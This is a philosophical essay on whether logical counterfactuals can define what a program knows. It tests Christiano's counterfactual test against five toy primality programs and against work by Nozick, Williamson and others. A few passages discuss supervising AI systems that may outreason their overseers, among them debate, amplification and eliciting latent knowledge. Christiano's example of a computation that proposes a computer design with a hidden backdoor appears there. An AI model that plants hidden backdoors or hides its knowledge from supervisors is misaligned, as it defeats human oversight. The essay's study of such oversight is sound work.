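# Can logical counterfactuals define what a computation knows?

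## What it would mean for a program to know something

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if some false statement of mathematics or logic were true, such as "If 9 were prime, it would have exactly two divisors." Philosophers and logicians disagree about whether such claims have any definite meaning, but several problems in the theory of knowledge and of rational agents seem to require them. One of these problems is defining what a computer program knows.

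*Towards formalizing universality* (Paul Christiano, 2019) considers a program C that takes a whole number and returns 1 or 0. The number 113327 is prime, and C(113327), the program's output for it, is 1. If C(113327) "would have been" 0 had 113327 been composite, that is, a product of smaller whole numbers, Christiano is willing to conclude that C "knows" that 113327 is prime. Similarly, if C(113327) would *probably* have been 0 had the number been composite, he says C knows that the number is "probably prime".

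A silent smoke detector is good evidence that there is no smoke, provided that it would have sounded if there had been any. A detector with a flat battery is also silent, but its silence is not evidence of anything about smoke. Robert Nozick built a well-known theory of human knowledge around conditionals of this kind. Smoke is possible, so anyone can test a detector by making some, but nobody can make 113327 composite to test a program in the same way. Christiano acknowledged this difficulty. He wrote that his test is not a precise definition, because it relies on logical counterfactuals, and that he was unsure whether anyone could make it precise.

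### Computations, reasoners and beliefs

Here, a computation is a fixed program run on a fixed input, so its output is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 2 and 3. Anyone with the code of C could derive that C(113327) = 1, given enough time, and no event could have made it false. Christiano's conditional therefore joins two mathematical claims, that 113327 is composite and that C returns 0 on it, and both are false.

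Even if mathematics settles all this in advance, it makes sense to speak of someone *knowing* it or failing to, because real reasoners are bounded. They have limited time and memory and cannot draw every consequence of what they accept. The usual model in epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies knowledge, leaves this out. In that model, an agent knows whatever holds in every world it considers possible. Mathematical truths hold in all possible worlds, so the agent knows every one of them, along with every consequence of anything else it knows. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience* gives the absurd consequence that someone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, knows all its theorems. One of those theorems is that 113327 is prime, so on this model a person who learned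 the axioms this morning already knows it without having done a single division. Since everyone knows it on this model, a test could not separate people who know it from people who don't.

Programs do not come with a list of their beliefs, so Christiano works with ascription procedures, which are rules that assign beliefs to a computation from its code, inputs and outputs. The counterfactual test is one of several such procedures he lists.

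The simplest way to find out what C believes is to put questions to it in a fixed encoding and either take its answers as its beliefs or look for the beliefs about hidden facts that would best explain those answers. Another way is to treat C as if it were trying to achieve something and work out what it would have to believe for its behaviour to make sense. An observer of a chess program, for example, can assume that it is trying to win, watch its moves, and infer that it believes a certain line of play is won for black, or that a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is a gain of one move). The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance, and *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) gives it a formal counterpart for random processes with inputs and outputs.

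Christiano also allows an observer to split a computation up. If a question-answering system gives different answers in Spanish and English, the observer may ascribe a separate set of beliefs to it in each language. If one part of a program arranges data in memory to speed up later steps, the observer may ascribe to that part beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data. These procedures don't have to be practical, because Christiano uses them only as hypothetical devices inside a definition.

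We can attribute beliefs to a program by asking it questions or rationalising its behaviour, but these methods are poor at showing which beliefs count as knowledge. A program might return 1 whatever number it receives. Given 113327, it returns 1, as a careful primality test would. An observer who assumes that the program is trying to report primes will infer that it believes every number is prime, including 113327. The belief about 113327 happens to be true, but hardly anyone would call it knowledge. The counterfactual test offers a reason, which is that the program would have returned 1 even if 113327 had not been prime.

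### Being better informed than a computation

Christiano was mainly studying proposals for supervising AI systems that may come to reason better than their supervisors, rather than trying to define knowledge. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Another is iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions by breaking them into easier ones and passing these to AI assistants. Whether either proposal keeps working as the systems improve seems to depend on whether the supervising side can understand everything the supervised computation understands. In reply to a reader, Christiano gave the example of a computation that proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If the backdoor would work, a supervisor who is better informed than the computation will know about it.

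Much the same worry appears in later work on eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a question of honesty, defined as a system accurately reporting its beliefs. The hard case is when the system is asked about variables hidden from the human interacting with it. This framing assumes that the system has beliefs to report.

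Christiano therefore needed to define the phrase "reasoner A is better informed than computation C". He says he has no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief, so he compares sets of beliefs instead of taking the more natural approach of comparing what A and C know. He represents a set of beliefs as an expectation E, a function that gives the value the believer expects each quantity X to have. A statement can be represented by a quantity X that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The expected value of X is then the probability that the believer gives to the statement.

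E₁ can be better informed than E₂ without being closer to the truth about every quantity, because someone who learns something true will still move away from the truth on some questions. For example, someone who learns that 117 is odd will reasonably become more confident that it is prime, even though it is not prime (117 = 9 × 13).

Christiano's alternative brings in a third set of beliefs, E, which serves as the point of view from which someone judges the other two. He says that E₁ *dominates* E₂, as judged from E, if for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ of the pair:

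E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

The left side is what E expects X to be after learning that the two sets of beliefs have the property Φ. The right side is what E, after learning the same thing, expects E₁'s expectation of X to be. If the two sides are always equal, then E defers to E₁ whatever it learns about E₁ and E₂. "Nice" means roughly that Φ is simple to define and that knowing finitely many of the two believers' expectations to some finite precision is enough to establish that Φ holds.

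For example, let X be 1 if some large number is prime and 0 if not. Let Φ state that E₁[X] lies strictly between 0.89 and 0.91, while E₂[X] lies strictly between 0.19 and 0.21. Given Φ, the right side of the equation must fall between 0.89 and 0.91, so the left side must as well. E therefore follows E₁ and gives no weight to E₂ when the two disagree. Since Φ may be any nice property, the same holds if Φ also states that E₂ was right about a dozen neighbouring numbers. In effect, under E, E₁ already takes account of anything useful in E₂.

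A reader raised a problem with this condition in the discussion under the post. Suppose X is a random number that only E has just thought of. E knows X exactly and E₁ does not, so the equation fails, however well informed E₁ is about everything else. The reader proposed a weaker condition, that once E has heard E₁[X], also hearing Φ should not change what E expects X to be. A reply in the same thread shows that this does not work either. Let Y be a bit that E knows and E₁ does not, let Z₀ and Z₁ be two quantities that E₁ knows and E does not, and let X be Z₀ if Y is 0 and Z₁ if Y is 1. If E₁ thinks the two values of Y are equally likely, then E₁[X] is the average of Z₀ and Z₁. A property Φ that closely fixes what E₁ believes about each of Z₀ and Z₁ tells E much more about X, because E knows which of the two to pick. Christiano accepts that, under his original condition, a reasoner who dominates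 from the point of view E must know every fact that E knows. He regards this as an artefact of the definition and hopes for a better one, which would probably have to tackle justified belief directly.

No fixed reasoner can dominate every computation, because computations can have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore considers a family of question-answering systems A[C], whose resources grow with the complexity of the computation C. In an idealised version, A[C] depends only on C's complexity, but in a practical version it may also use C itself as a hint, for example by inspecting a record of C's run. He is most interested in the case where A[C] is only slightly more powerful than C. He calls the family *ascription universal* if, for every computation C, the beliefs that A[C] states when asked dominate the beliefs that any reasonable ascription procedure assigns to C.

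### Which ascriptions are reasonable

Christiano uses the word "any" deliberately. He doubts that there is a single right answer even to what a particular human "really" believes, and he does not look for one for programs. An observer could treat a chess program as trying to win and infer what it believes about chess, or treat it as trying to look like a human player and infer what it believes about people. Christiano asks A[C] to do better than both sets of beliefs. Allowing more procedures for inferring beliefs can only make this demand stricter, and he expects crazier sets of beliefs to be easier to beat.

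He leaves "reasonable" vague and calls it the biggest source of informality in the definition. His guiding idea is that the procedure for ascribing beliefs must not do the difficult computation itself. A procedure that factored 113327 and then attributed the result to whatever object it was examining would ascribe a true belief about 113327 even to an object that computes nothing.

Readers asked Christiano whether even very simple programs have beliefs. One wanted an example of a simple, transparent algorithm to which anyone could meaningfully ascribe a belief. Does a program that adds two numbers have beliefs about the rules of addition? Does a program that converts GIF images to JPEG believe that one format is better? Another reader was willing to say that quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, believes that 5 is less than 6. Christiano answered that he was not assuming there is a fact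 about what a system believes. He would even let a procedure ascribe arbitrary fixed beliefs to the adding program, including beliefs about which operations will please God. This does no harm, because a computation becomes harder to dominate through actual work that causes its beliefs to be accurate, not through arbitrary beliefs.

One commenter raised a further, deeper objection. He took the method to be, roughly, deducing beliefs from outputs, and said he had shown that an agent's *preferences* cannot in general be deduced from its outputs, even with a bias towards simple explanations. The same behaviour fits a rational agent with one set of aims and an irrational agent with quite different aims. The observer has to make assumptions about the agent's irrationality, and so ends up "prescribing" beliefs to the system instead of discovering them. For the purposes of universality, Christiano's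 reply to the first reader answers much of this objection. If there was never a unique set of beliefs to recover, failing to recover it matters little, and A[C] has to beat all the candidate sets of beliefs anyway.

That answer is not enough to define knowledge. If permitted ascriptions can give the belief that 113327 is prime both to the always-1 program and to a program that has checked every possible divisor, then the ascribed beliefs don't distinguish the two programs. The programs differ only in the "actual work", which Christiano does not define. Of the procedures on his list, only the counterfactual test is meant to detect that work. He also refers readers to Scott Garrabrant's idea "knowledge is freedom", which defines knowledge by what a system can do with a fact.

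### Five programs that return 1

The post gives only one example and doesn't specify C's code, but the result of Christiano's test depends on that code. The following five programs all return 1 on 113327, and a proposal for making the test precise should handle each of them.

| Program | Rule | Mistakes | Intended verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIAL | Divide by every integer from 2 up to the square root; return 1 if none divides exactly | None | Knows |
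| CONSTANT | Return 1 | Every composite number | Does not know |
| TABLE | Return 1 if the number is on a stored list of primes | None within the range of the list | Disputed |
| FERMAT | Return 1 if 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by n | Rare; 341 is the smallest composite that passes | Very probably knows |
| LASTDIGIT | Return 1 if the number ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | Common; 9 and 21 pass | Has weak evidence |

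TRIAL is a clear example of a program whose computation justifies its answer. If a number is the product of two smaller ones, the lesser of the two cannot exceed the number's square root. Since 113327 lies between 336² = 112,896 and 337² = 113,569, TRIAL has to divide it by every integer from 2 to 336. All 335 divisions leave a remainder, which proves that the number is prime. CONSTANT ignores its input and always gives the same answer, which happens to be correct for 113327.

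FERMAT rests on a theorem of Pierre de Fermat: if n is an odd prime, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by n. The program relies on the converse, which is not always true. The smallest composite exception is 341, which is 11 × 31. Since 2¹⁰ = 1024 = 3 × 341 + 1, the tenth power of 2 leaves remainder 1 on division by 341. The 340th power is the tenth power raised to the 34th, so it also leaves remainder 1, and FERMAT wrongly returns 1. Of the 830 composite numbers below a thousand, FERMAT returns 1 on only three: 341, 561 and 645. LASTDIGIT, which rules out only even numbers and multiples of 5, returns 1 on 233 of them, so a number that passes may well be composite. These two programs test the probabilistic half of Christiano's suggestion. A good account should place FERMAT close to TRIAL, and LASTDIGIT well below it but above CONSTANT.

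TABLE is the hard case. Suppose its list contains every prime up to a million and nothing else. Then TABLE and TRIAL give the same output on every whole number from 2 to a million. One reason to say that TABLE knows which of these numbers are prime is that it is never wrong about them. Another is that we usually say people who look up a prime in a printed table know that it is prime. But nothing TABLE does when it runs involves divisibility. If a misprint had put a composite number on the list, TABLE would return 1 for it, just as it does for primes.

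Christiano's dominance condition is compatible with the second view. It applies to the *descriptions* of two sets of beliefs, so E may trust one computation and distrust another that produces the same numbers. In his example, one computation has a result written into its code and the other does a lot of work to estimate it. E might trust only the second, even if the written-in result happens to be correct. This makes sense only if E is a bounded reasoner that cannot immediately tell what each computation will output.

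In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Evan Hubinger notes that a training process can produce an algorithm that does no reasoning and merely holds something like a lookup table, whose entries are dangerous because of the process that filled them in. He suggests that a definition should therefore also consider the beliefs of whatever systems helped to create a system when ascribing beliefs to it. For TABLE, that means whoever or whatever compiled the list. If the list came from running TRIAL on every number up to a million, the work was done earlier and elsewhere. That seems right, but it does not settle whether TABLE now knows that 113327 is prime or merely stores what something else found out. Since intuitions divide here, a proposal should not be rejected for implying either answer, though explaining why people hesitate would count in its favour.

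Any account of the conditional "had 113327 been composite, the program would have returned 0" has less freedom with the other four programs, and it must meet two requirements. First, the conditional must have a definite truth value for each program, or a definite probability in the case of FERMAT and LASTDIGIT. Some rule has to determine that value, and it is not enough that people who look at TRIAL feel sure of the answer. Second, the values must yield the intended verdicts. The rule that every conditional with an impossible supposition is true meets the first requirement but fails the second. It implies that CONSTANT, which can return only 1, would have returned 0 had 113327 been composite, so CONSTANT would count as knowing the same thing as TRIAL.

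## Why a false mathematical assumption has no settled consequences

The standard ways of working out what follows from an assumption are proof, conditional probability and the comparison of possible worlds. None of them settles whether TRIAL would have returned 0 if 113327 had been composite, although anyone who reads its code will want to say yes. Proof and possible worlds support that answer and its opposite equally well, and conditional probability gives no answer.

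One could first try to define the consequences of an assumption as whatever can be proved from it. If 113327 is composite, it has a factor between 2 and 336, so one of TRIAL's divisions leaves no remainder and TRIAL returns 0. But all 335 of TRIAL's divisions leave a remainder, so TRIAL also returns 1. This second argument doesn't use the assumption, but in classical logic a valid argument stays valid when an assumption is added. Anything can be proved from these two contradictory conclusions. For example, since TRIAL returns 1, either TRIAL returns 1 or CONSTANT returns 0. But TRIAL returns 0, so it does not return 1, and therefore CONSTANT returns 0.

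In probability theory, the probability of B given A is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of A. If every mathematical truth has probability 1, then "113327 is composite" has probability 0, and the probability that TRIAL returns 0 given that the number is composite is 0 divided by 0. Some theorists take conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. This approach helps with events that have probability zero but could still happen, such as a dart landing on one exact point. The philosopher Timothy Williamson points out in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that it does not help when A holds in no case. If A guarantees B, the probability of B given A should be 1. An A that never holds guarantees both B and not-B, so each would get probability 1, but their probabilities must add up to 1.

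On the standard account of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the possible worlds most like ours among those where its antecedent holds. To evaluate "if there had been smoke, the detector would have sounded", we consider worlds much like this one but with smoke in the kitchen. 113327 is prime in every possible world, so no world can be a counterexample to "had it been composite, TRIAL would have returned 0", and the conditional is true. "Had it been composite, TRIAL would have returned 1" is true for the same reason. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent a *counterpossible*, and *vacuism* is the view that every counterpossible is true because its antecedent is impossible.

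### Falsehoods that the axioms leave open

A short calculation refutes some false mathematical statements, such as "7 divides 113327". Others can be refuted only by a long proof. One example is the negation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no two positive cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem, published in 1995, runs to more than a hundred pages. Some standard axioms cannot refute certain false statements at all. Kurt Gödel showed that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. In that case, "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is false, but Peano arithmetic cannot refute it.

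Logicians can describe quite precisely how the false statement "the axioms of arithmetic prove 0 = 1" could be true in a model. A nonstandard model of arithmetic satisfies all the axioms but contains extra elements larger than every ordinary number. In some of these models, one of the extra elements fits the formal definition of a code for a proof of 0 = 1. Nobody could write that proof out, because its length is not an ordinary finite number. The axioms and the false statement are both true in such a model, but there are many such models, and what else is true varies between them.

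No such model exists for the supposition that 113327 is composite. A statement holds in some model of a set of axioms exactly when the axioms do not refute it, and even very weak axioms refute this one. Robinson arithmetic has only the elementary rules for counting, adding and multiplying, without mathematical induction. It still proves the value of every product of specific numbers, and it proves that the only numbers below 113327 are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 113326. These facts are enough to rule out each of the roughly 13 billion candidate pairs of factors. The extra elements of a nonstandard model are all too large to be factors. Weakening the axioms enough to let 113327 be composite would mean dropping rules so basic that it would no longer be clear what "divide" means in TRIAL's code.

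Fermat's Last Theorem also has no counterexample in any model of the axioms behind Wiles's proof. The proof's length matters only to a bounded reasoner, who could suppose the theorem false and work for years without reaching a contradiction. Someone who supposes that 113327 is composite is in the same position until they do the divisions.

### What else would have to change

Supposing that 113,327 is composite doesn't settle which factors it has. Suppose 7 is one of them, so that 7 × 16,189 is 113,327 instead of 113,323. Each step down the seven times table takes away 7, so 7 × 16,188 would be 113,320 instead of 113,316, and after 16,189 steps, 7 × 0 would be 4. To keep 7 × 0 equal to 0, at least one step in the table has to differ from 7. Perhaps 7 × 16,188 is still 113,316 and the next step up adds 11, but the supposition doesn't settle where the change comes.

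The verdicts on the programs depend on these choices. If we leave all of TRIAL's actual remainders in place, it returns 1 even on the supposition, so the most careful of the five programs fails the counterfactual test for knowledge. If the altered product also changes the result of TRIAL's division by 7, TRIAL returns 0. A version of TRIAL that stopped dividing at 100 would return 0 if the factor were 7, but 1 if the smallest factor were 211. FERMAT's output depends on whether the imagined composite is one of the rare ones, like 341, that pass its test. LASTDIGIT returns 1 whatever happens to the multiplication table, because 113327 still ends in 7. It therefore gets the same verdict as CONSTANT, although LASTDIGIT is supposed to have weak evidence.

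### Are all counterpossibles true?

Williamson does not think the semantics of counterfactuals should answer such questions. He defends vacuism, and one of his arguments uses two principles. The first is that replacing the antecedent or consequent of a counterfactual with a necessarily equivalent statement does not change the counterfactual's truth value. The second is that "if A and B were so, A would be so" is always true.

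The second principle implies, for example, that if CONSTANT returned 0 and also did not return 0, it would return 0. Neither this antecedent nor "113327 is composite" is true in any possible world, so the two are necessarily equivalent. The first principle then lets us substitute one for the other, which gives "if 113327 were composite, CONSTANT would return 0". The same argument works for any other consequent.

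Williamson argues that we rely on something like the first principle elsewhere, even though it looks suspicious here. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for Venus. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, it would have hit Phosphorus, because ordinary counterfactuals are about things themselves, not our descriptions of them. He finds it implausible that "if" works completely differently in the unusual case of an impossible antecedent.

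His other main argument comes from mathematical practice. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that p is the largest and considers p! + 1, where p! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to p. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, since dividing it by any prime up to p leaves remainder 1. It would also be composite, since it is larger than p. In explaining the proof, the mathematician asserts both conditionals, though their consequents contradict each other. Anyone who denies one of them to prevent an impossible supposition from having contradictory consequences seems to reject a good proof.

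Most people nevertheless feel sure that some counterpossibles are false. Williamson's example is "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would also be divisible by 3." We reject this because a number one above a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But an equally good argument supports it. If 3 divided 289, then since it also divides 288, it would divide their difference, 1, and therefore every number, including 290. According to Williamson, we judge a conditional by supposing its antecedent and seeing what we think of the consequent, and once we accept "if A, then B" we reject "if A, then not B". This works well when A is possible, but when A is impossible we would eventually reach both B and not-B, and we accept whichever we reach first.

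He means this to discredit the intuitions, but for two of the test programs the race gives the result Christiano would want. If we have TRIAL's code and suppose that 113327 is composite, we reach "it returns 0" in a couple of steps, but we would need 335 divisions to reach "it returns 1". For CONSTANT, we reach "it returns 1" at once, while "it returns 0" requires a detour through a contradiction. For FERMAT, repeated squaring finds the remainder of 2¹¹³³²⁶ in 16 squarings and a few doublings, so we reach "it returns 1" fairly quickly. No similarly short route leads to "it returns 0", because a composite number does not always fail FERMAT's test. The race would therefore imply that FERMAT lacks knowledge it very probably has. The result also depends on who runs the race, since someone who already knows the 335 remainders has little left to do to reach "TRIAL returns 1".

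Berto, French and colleagues (2017) reject vacuism in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*. They add impossible worlds, which are descriptions of how things could not be, to the standard account, so that a counterpossible can be false. They also drop the rule that whatever follows logically from a consequent is also a consequence of the supposition. Under that rule, if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining, which they think is wrong. Necessarily equivalent statements can also differ in truth value at an impossible world, and this blocks the swap in the argument about CONSTANT. These changes are less drastic than they look, because the usual rules still hold whenever the antecedent is possible, provided that possible worlds always count as closer to ours than impossible ones.

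Berto and colleagues appeal to context to deal with mathematical proofs. During a proof, people hold the facts of addition and multiplication fixed, so both conditionals about p! + 1 are true. In other conversations they may hold less fixed. Suppose someone asks me what 5 + 7 is, and I answer 11. It seems that if 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got the sum wrong. Williamson argues that I would also have got it right, because if 5 + 7 were 13 then 5 + 6 would be 12, and another eleven such steps give 0 = 1. I gave 0 right answers, so I would then have given 1. Berto and colleagues reply that the argument for "right" relies on holding fixed everything the argument for "wrong" does, plus the rules for counting down. Someone supposing that 5 + 7 is 13 has little reason to keep those rules.

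They also doubt Williamson's explanation of the intuitions. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" seems false, and so does "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday." If we rejected a counterpossible only after accepting its opposite, we could not reject both. They add that we don't need to judge the opposite conditional first, since we can imagine the supposed situation and check the consequent directly. Williamson's published account allows for direct checking, so this last point does little to undermine it. The Tuesday pair is harder for him to explain, although someone who feels that both sentences are false may only be noticing that the supposition gives no reason to expect either consequent.

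I find the appeal to context convincing as an answer to the argument from proofs, but much less useful for defining what a program knows. If we hold all of arithmetic fixed, TRIAL returns both 0 and 1. If we hold fixed the link between having a factor and failing a division, it returns 0, and if we hold the remainders fixed, it returns 1. Berto and colleagues give no rule for choosing among these, and don't need one for their purposes. A definition of knowledge needs such a rule, because otherwise TRIAL would know that 113327 is prime in some conversations and not in others.

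Barbara Vetter, in *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists*, discusses an example very close to Christiano's, in which Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan suggest that a computer could be disposed to display a mathematical impossibility if it were true. Vetter denies that such dispositions exist. She thinks some counterpossibles can be true and others false, but only if we read them as being about evidence. She borrows a case from Dorothy Edgington, in which the organiser of a treasure hunt reveals that the treasure is in the attic or the garden. After finding it in the attic, a player explains why she sent her partner outside by saying, "if it hadn't been in the attic it would have been in the garden." She is reporting what her evidence would have led her to conclude, even though the organiser may never have considered hiding the treasure in the garden.

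On Vetter's reading, Christiano's conditional is about what someone with particular evidence would conclude about TRIAL if they assumed that 113327 is composite. This question is sensible, but its answer depends on that person's evidence as well as on TRIAL. The definition would have to specify whose evidence counts, and that person could not be someone who has already done the divisions.

### Is every account circular?

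Perhaps counterfactuals cannot be explained without relying on counterfactuals. *$1000 USD prize* offered that sum for the best post engaging with Chris Leong's claim that counterfactuals make sense only from within the counterfactual perspective. He argues that they do not seem to exist in any literal sense, yet we cannot do without them. He also warns that a theory can rely on them without mentioning them. A person might manipulate symbols correctly without the concept of a counterfactual, but could not understand or even describe the procedure without rules such as "if given this string, do that", which also cover strings that nobody ever supplies.

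TRIAL's code contains many of these rules. For example, "If a division comes out exactly, return 0" applies to a case that does not occur when TRIAL runs on 113327. To say that a machine is running TRIAL and not CONSTANT, when both programs have just printed 1, we also have to say what it would have done with another number. This is true even if, as a sceptic could argue, the code merely defines a function, and a function is just a list of inputs paired with outputs.

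Leong thinks the circle is acceptable, because all justification is circular in the end and evolution gave us counterfactuals as a useful heuristic. In a follow-up, *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, he admits that he hadn't known how to apply his idea because he didn't know how to work with a circular theory of knowledge. The ordinary counterfactuals in TRIAL's code are about possible inputs, such as 113329 or 9. Even if Leong is right, accepting those as basic doesn't tell us which factor 113327 would have had.

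### Paying for a wrong answer

*Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, TailCalled's winning entry for Leong's prize, separates the counterfactuals we use to make decisions from counterfactuals in general. The distinction matters here because most interest in logical counterfactuals comes from decision theory. If an agent is a fixed program in a fixed situation, its choice is a mathematical fact, so when it considers an option it will not take, it supposes something false about its own output and asks what would happen in the world. Christiano instead supposes something false about a number and asks what a program would output.

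A decision theorist can test an account of such suppositions by building an agent that acts on it and seeing how much the agent earns. A bad account can make the agent lose money. For example, an agent choosing between five dollars and ten may take the five because of a misleading proof about what would happen if it took the ten. The test is indirect, since nobody observes the result of the option the agent rejected, and theorists disagree about which problems are fair.

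It is hard to find anything comparable for "had 113327 been composite, TRIAL would have returned 0". No choice makes the antecedent true, and nobody loses money by getting the conditional wrong. We can check an account of such conditionals against the intended verdicts on TRIAL and CONSTANT, but those verdicts come partly from the intuitions that Williamson distrusts.

Christiano may have a better test. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he expects the right definition to be closely tied to its intended use, which for him is checking that a supervisor is better informed than the computation it supervises. A definition that missed something the computation had really worked out could leave the supervisor open to a trick, such as the hidden backdoor in the computer design. For that purpose, crediting CONSTANT with knowledge would do little harm, just like giving the adding program arbitrary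 beliefs, but it would be a problem for someone who wants to know what knowledge is.

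## Knowledge as tracking the truth

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a chapter abridged from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, defines human knowledge as belief that tracks the truth, a definition very close to Christiano's test. Nozick began with a simpler idea, that a person knows a fact when the fact causes the belief. He gave it up partly because it fits mathematics poorly, since the primality of 113327 doesn't seem to cause anything, including TRIAL's answer.

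He replaced the causal link with a conditional: if p were not true, the person would not believe p. This explains the kind of case Edmund Gettier made famous, in which a belief is true and justified but is not knowledge. Suppose I have good evidence that one visitor to my office owns a Ford. He no longer does, but a second visitor, a stranger to me, owns one. My belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is true and justified, but I don't know it, and I would still have believed it if nobody there had owned one.

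The conditional also has to mention the method used to form the belief. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, her family would tell her he was well, to spare her, and she would believe them. She still knows he is well, because she can see him. *Sensitivity, safety, and impossible worlds* (Melchior, 2020) sets out Nozick's four conditions with the method included. Each condition has a counterpart for a program.

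| Condition | A person S using method M | A program C run on 113327 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | p is true | 113327 is prime |
| Belief | S believes p by M | C returns 1 |
| Sensitivity | If p were false and S used M to settle whether p, S would not believe p by M | If 113327 were composite and C ran on it, C would not return 1 |
| Adherence | If p were true and S used M to settle whether p, S would believe p by M | If 113327 were prime and C ran on it, C would return 1 |

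Nozick added adherence to handle a case in which scientists stimulate the brain of a man in a tank, making him believe that he is in a tank. His belief is true, and he would not have it if he were outside the tank, so it is sensitive. But the scientists could just as well have given him the opposite belief, so he does not know that he is in a tank.

In the right-hand column, the method is C's code, and returning 1 counts as believing that the input is prime. Christiano's proposal is almost exactly the sensitivity condition. Christiano requires the output to be 0, whereas Nozick requires only that it not be 1, but this difference matters only for programs that can also answer "don't know". Christiano has no adherence condition, and nothing in Nozick's four conditions corresponds to Christiano's "probably".

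### Why CONSTANT passes

On the standard account of counterfactuals, every counterpossible is true, so every program, including CONSTANT, meets the sensitivity condition for "113327 is prime". Melchior calls this the necessity problem. If knowledge were just true, sensitive belief, anyone who believed a mathematical truth would know it, even if they had only guessed it. In one of his examples, a pocket calculator shows 182 whatever anyone types into it. Someone who uses it to multiply 13 by 14 gets a belief that is true and, on the standard account, sensitive.

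The main rival to sensitivity is *safety*, the condition that the person could not easily have believed p falsely. In Ernest Sosa's version, if S were to believe p, p would be true. This is the contrapositive of sensitivity, but a counterfactual is not equivalent to its contrapositive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* illustrates this with an example from David Lewis. Suppose that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. It doesn't follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have too, and in Lewis's example he would have gone. But safety fails for necessary truths in the same way as sensitivity. If p is true in every possible world, it is true in every world where someone believes it, so CONSTANT's belief about 113327 is also safe.

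*Sensitivity Actually*, by Blome-Tillmann, argues that defenders of sensitivity can't solve the problem by limiting the theory to facts that might have been otherwise and leaving mathematics to another theory. In the paper's example, Hannah turns on the television to watch the Wimbledon final. The live broadcast has failed, and the BBC is showing last year's final, which Federer won. He has in fact just won this year's final too. Hannah believes that he has just won but does not know it, and sensitivity seems to explain why, because she would have believed it even if he had lost. In a second case, she believes "Federer just won, or 4657 is prime", purely because of what she saw. Since 4657 is prime, this belief is necessarily true and therefore automatically sensitive. She still doesn't know it, and the reason seems to be the same as before. Since a lack of sensitivity can't be the reason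 in the second case, Blome-Tillmann doubts that it is the reason in the first.

### Damien, who always answers 666

Nozick saw that sensitivity is trivial for necessary truths, so he relied on adherence to determine whether someone knows them. Suppose someone correctly guesses that 369 + 963 = 1332. They could easily have guessed another number, so in many nearby worlds they use the same method without reaching this belief. Adherence fails, so the guesser does not know the sum.

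Melchior replies with the case of Damien, a poor mathematician born into a satanic cult. The cult teaches that any two three-digit numbers add up to 666, and Damien accepts this without question. He therefore believes that 352 + 314 = 666, which happens to be right. 666 is so central to the cult that in every nearby world it teaches him the same thing. His belief is true and trivially sensitive, and he would hold it whenever he consulted the doctrine, so he meets all four of Nozick's conditions.

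CONSTANT is the program equivalent of Damien, except that a different upbringing could have changed Damien's mind, while CONSTANT's code returns 1 in every possible world. The outputs of the other four test programs are also the same in every possible world. Adherence can exclude a program that tosses coins, but that program also satisfies adherence once the results of the tosses are part of a fixed input. Adherence is therefore as trivial as sensitivity for computations.

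### René, who trusts a list

Duncan Pritchard's repair is to consider every belief the method might have produced, not just the one in question. If someone believes that 5 + 7 is 12 because of a coin toss, that belief could not have been false, but the same method could easily have led them to a false belief about some other sum. Blome-Tillmann similarly counts a belief as safe if the person couldn't easily have formed a false belief by the same method. His example is Will, who believes that 4657 is prime because a wildly unreliable guru told him so. The guru could easily have said the same of 4659, which is divisible by 3.

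Blome-Tillmann considers treating sensitivity the same way, by requiring that the method could not easily have produced an *insensitive* belief. He thinks this is just a safety condition under another name. In his examples, the insensitive beliefs the method might have produced are insensitive because they are false, so the risk of falsehood already explains the failure.

The repair excludes Damien's method, which would almost always mislead him because only 467 of the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers add up to 666. The repair also excludes CONSTANT, as long as someone could easily have run it on a composite number such as 113328.

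Melchior answers with the example of René, who lives in 1950 and belongs to a group called the Fermatists. They believe every theorem that Fermat proved, plus his Last Theorem, because an old document lists them all without proofs. Wiles didn't prove the Last Theorem until decades later, but everything on the list is true, so René's method doesn't give him a false belief in any nearby world. On Pritchard's account, he therefore knows Fermat's Last Theorem.

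A defender of safety might object that the document's list could perhaps have included a mistake. Fermat also believed that every number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime, which Euler later showed is false for n = 5. Melchior can stipulate that the document could not have included this mistake. A program needs no such stipulation. TABLE's list is part of its code, so a program with a different list would be a different program.

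TABLE resembles René in reading truths off a list without checking them. But Melchior allows that people learn mathematics from textbooks that leave out the proofs. He says the difference is that somebody, perhaps the author, has proved the textbook's theorems, whereas nobody involved in producing René's document had proved the Last Theorem. This explains why people hesitate over TABLE. It is like a reader of a good textbook if someone compiled its list by running TRIAL, but like René if the list is a lucky guess. The code is identical in both cases, so a rule based only on code, inputs and outputs can't distinguish them.

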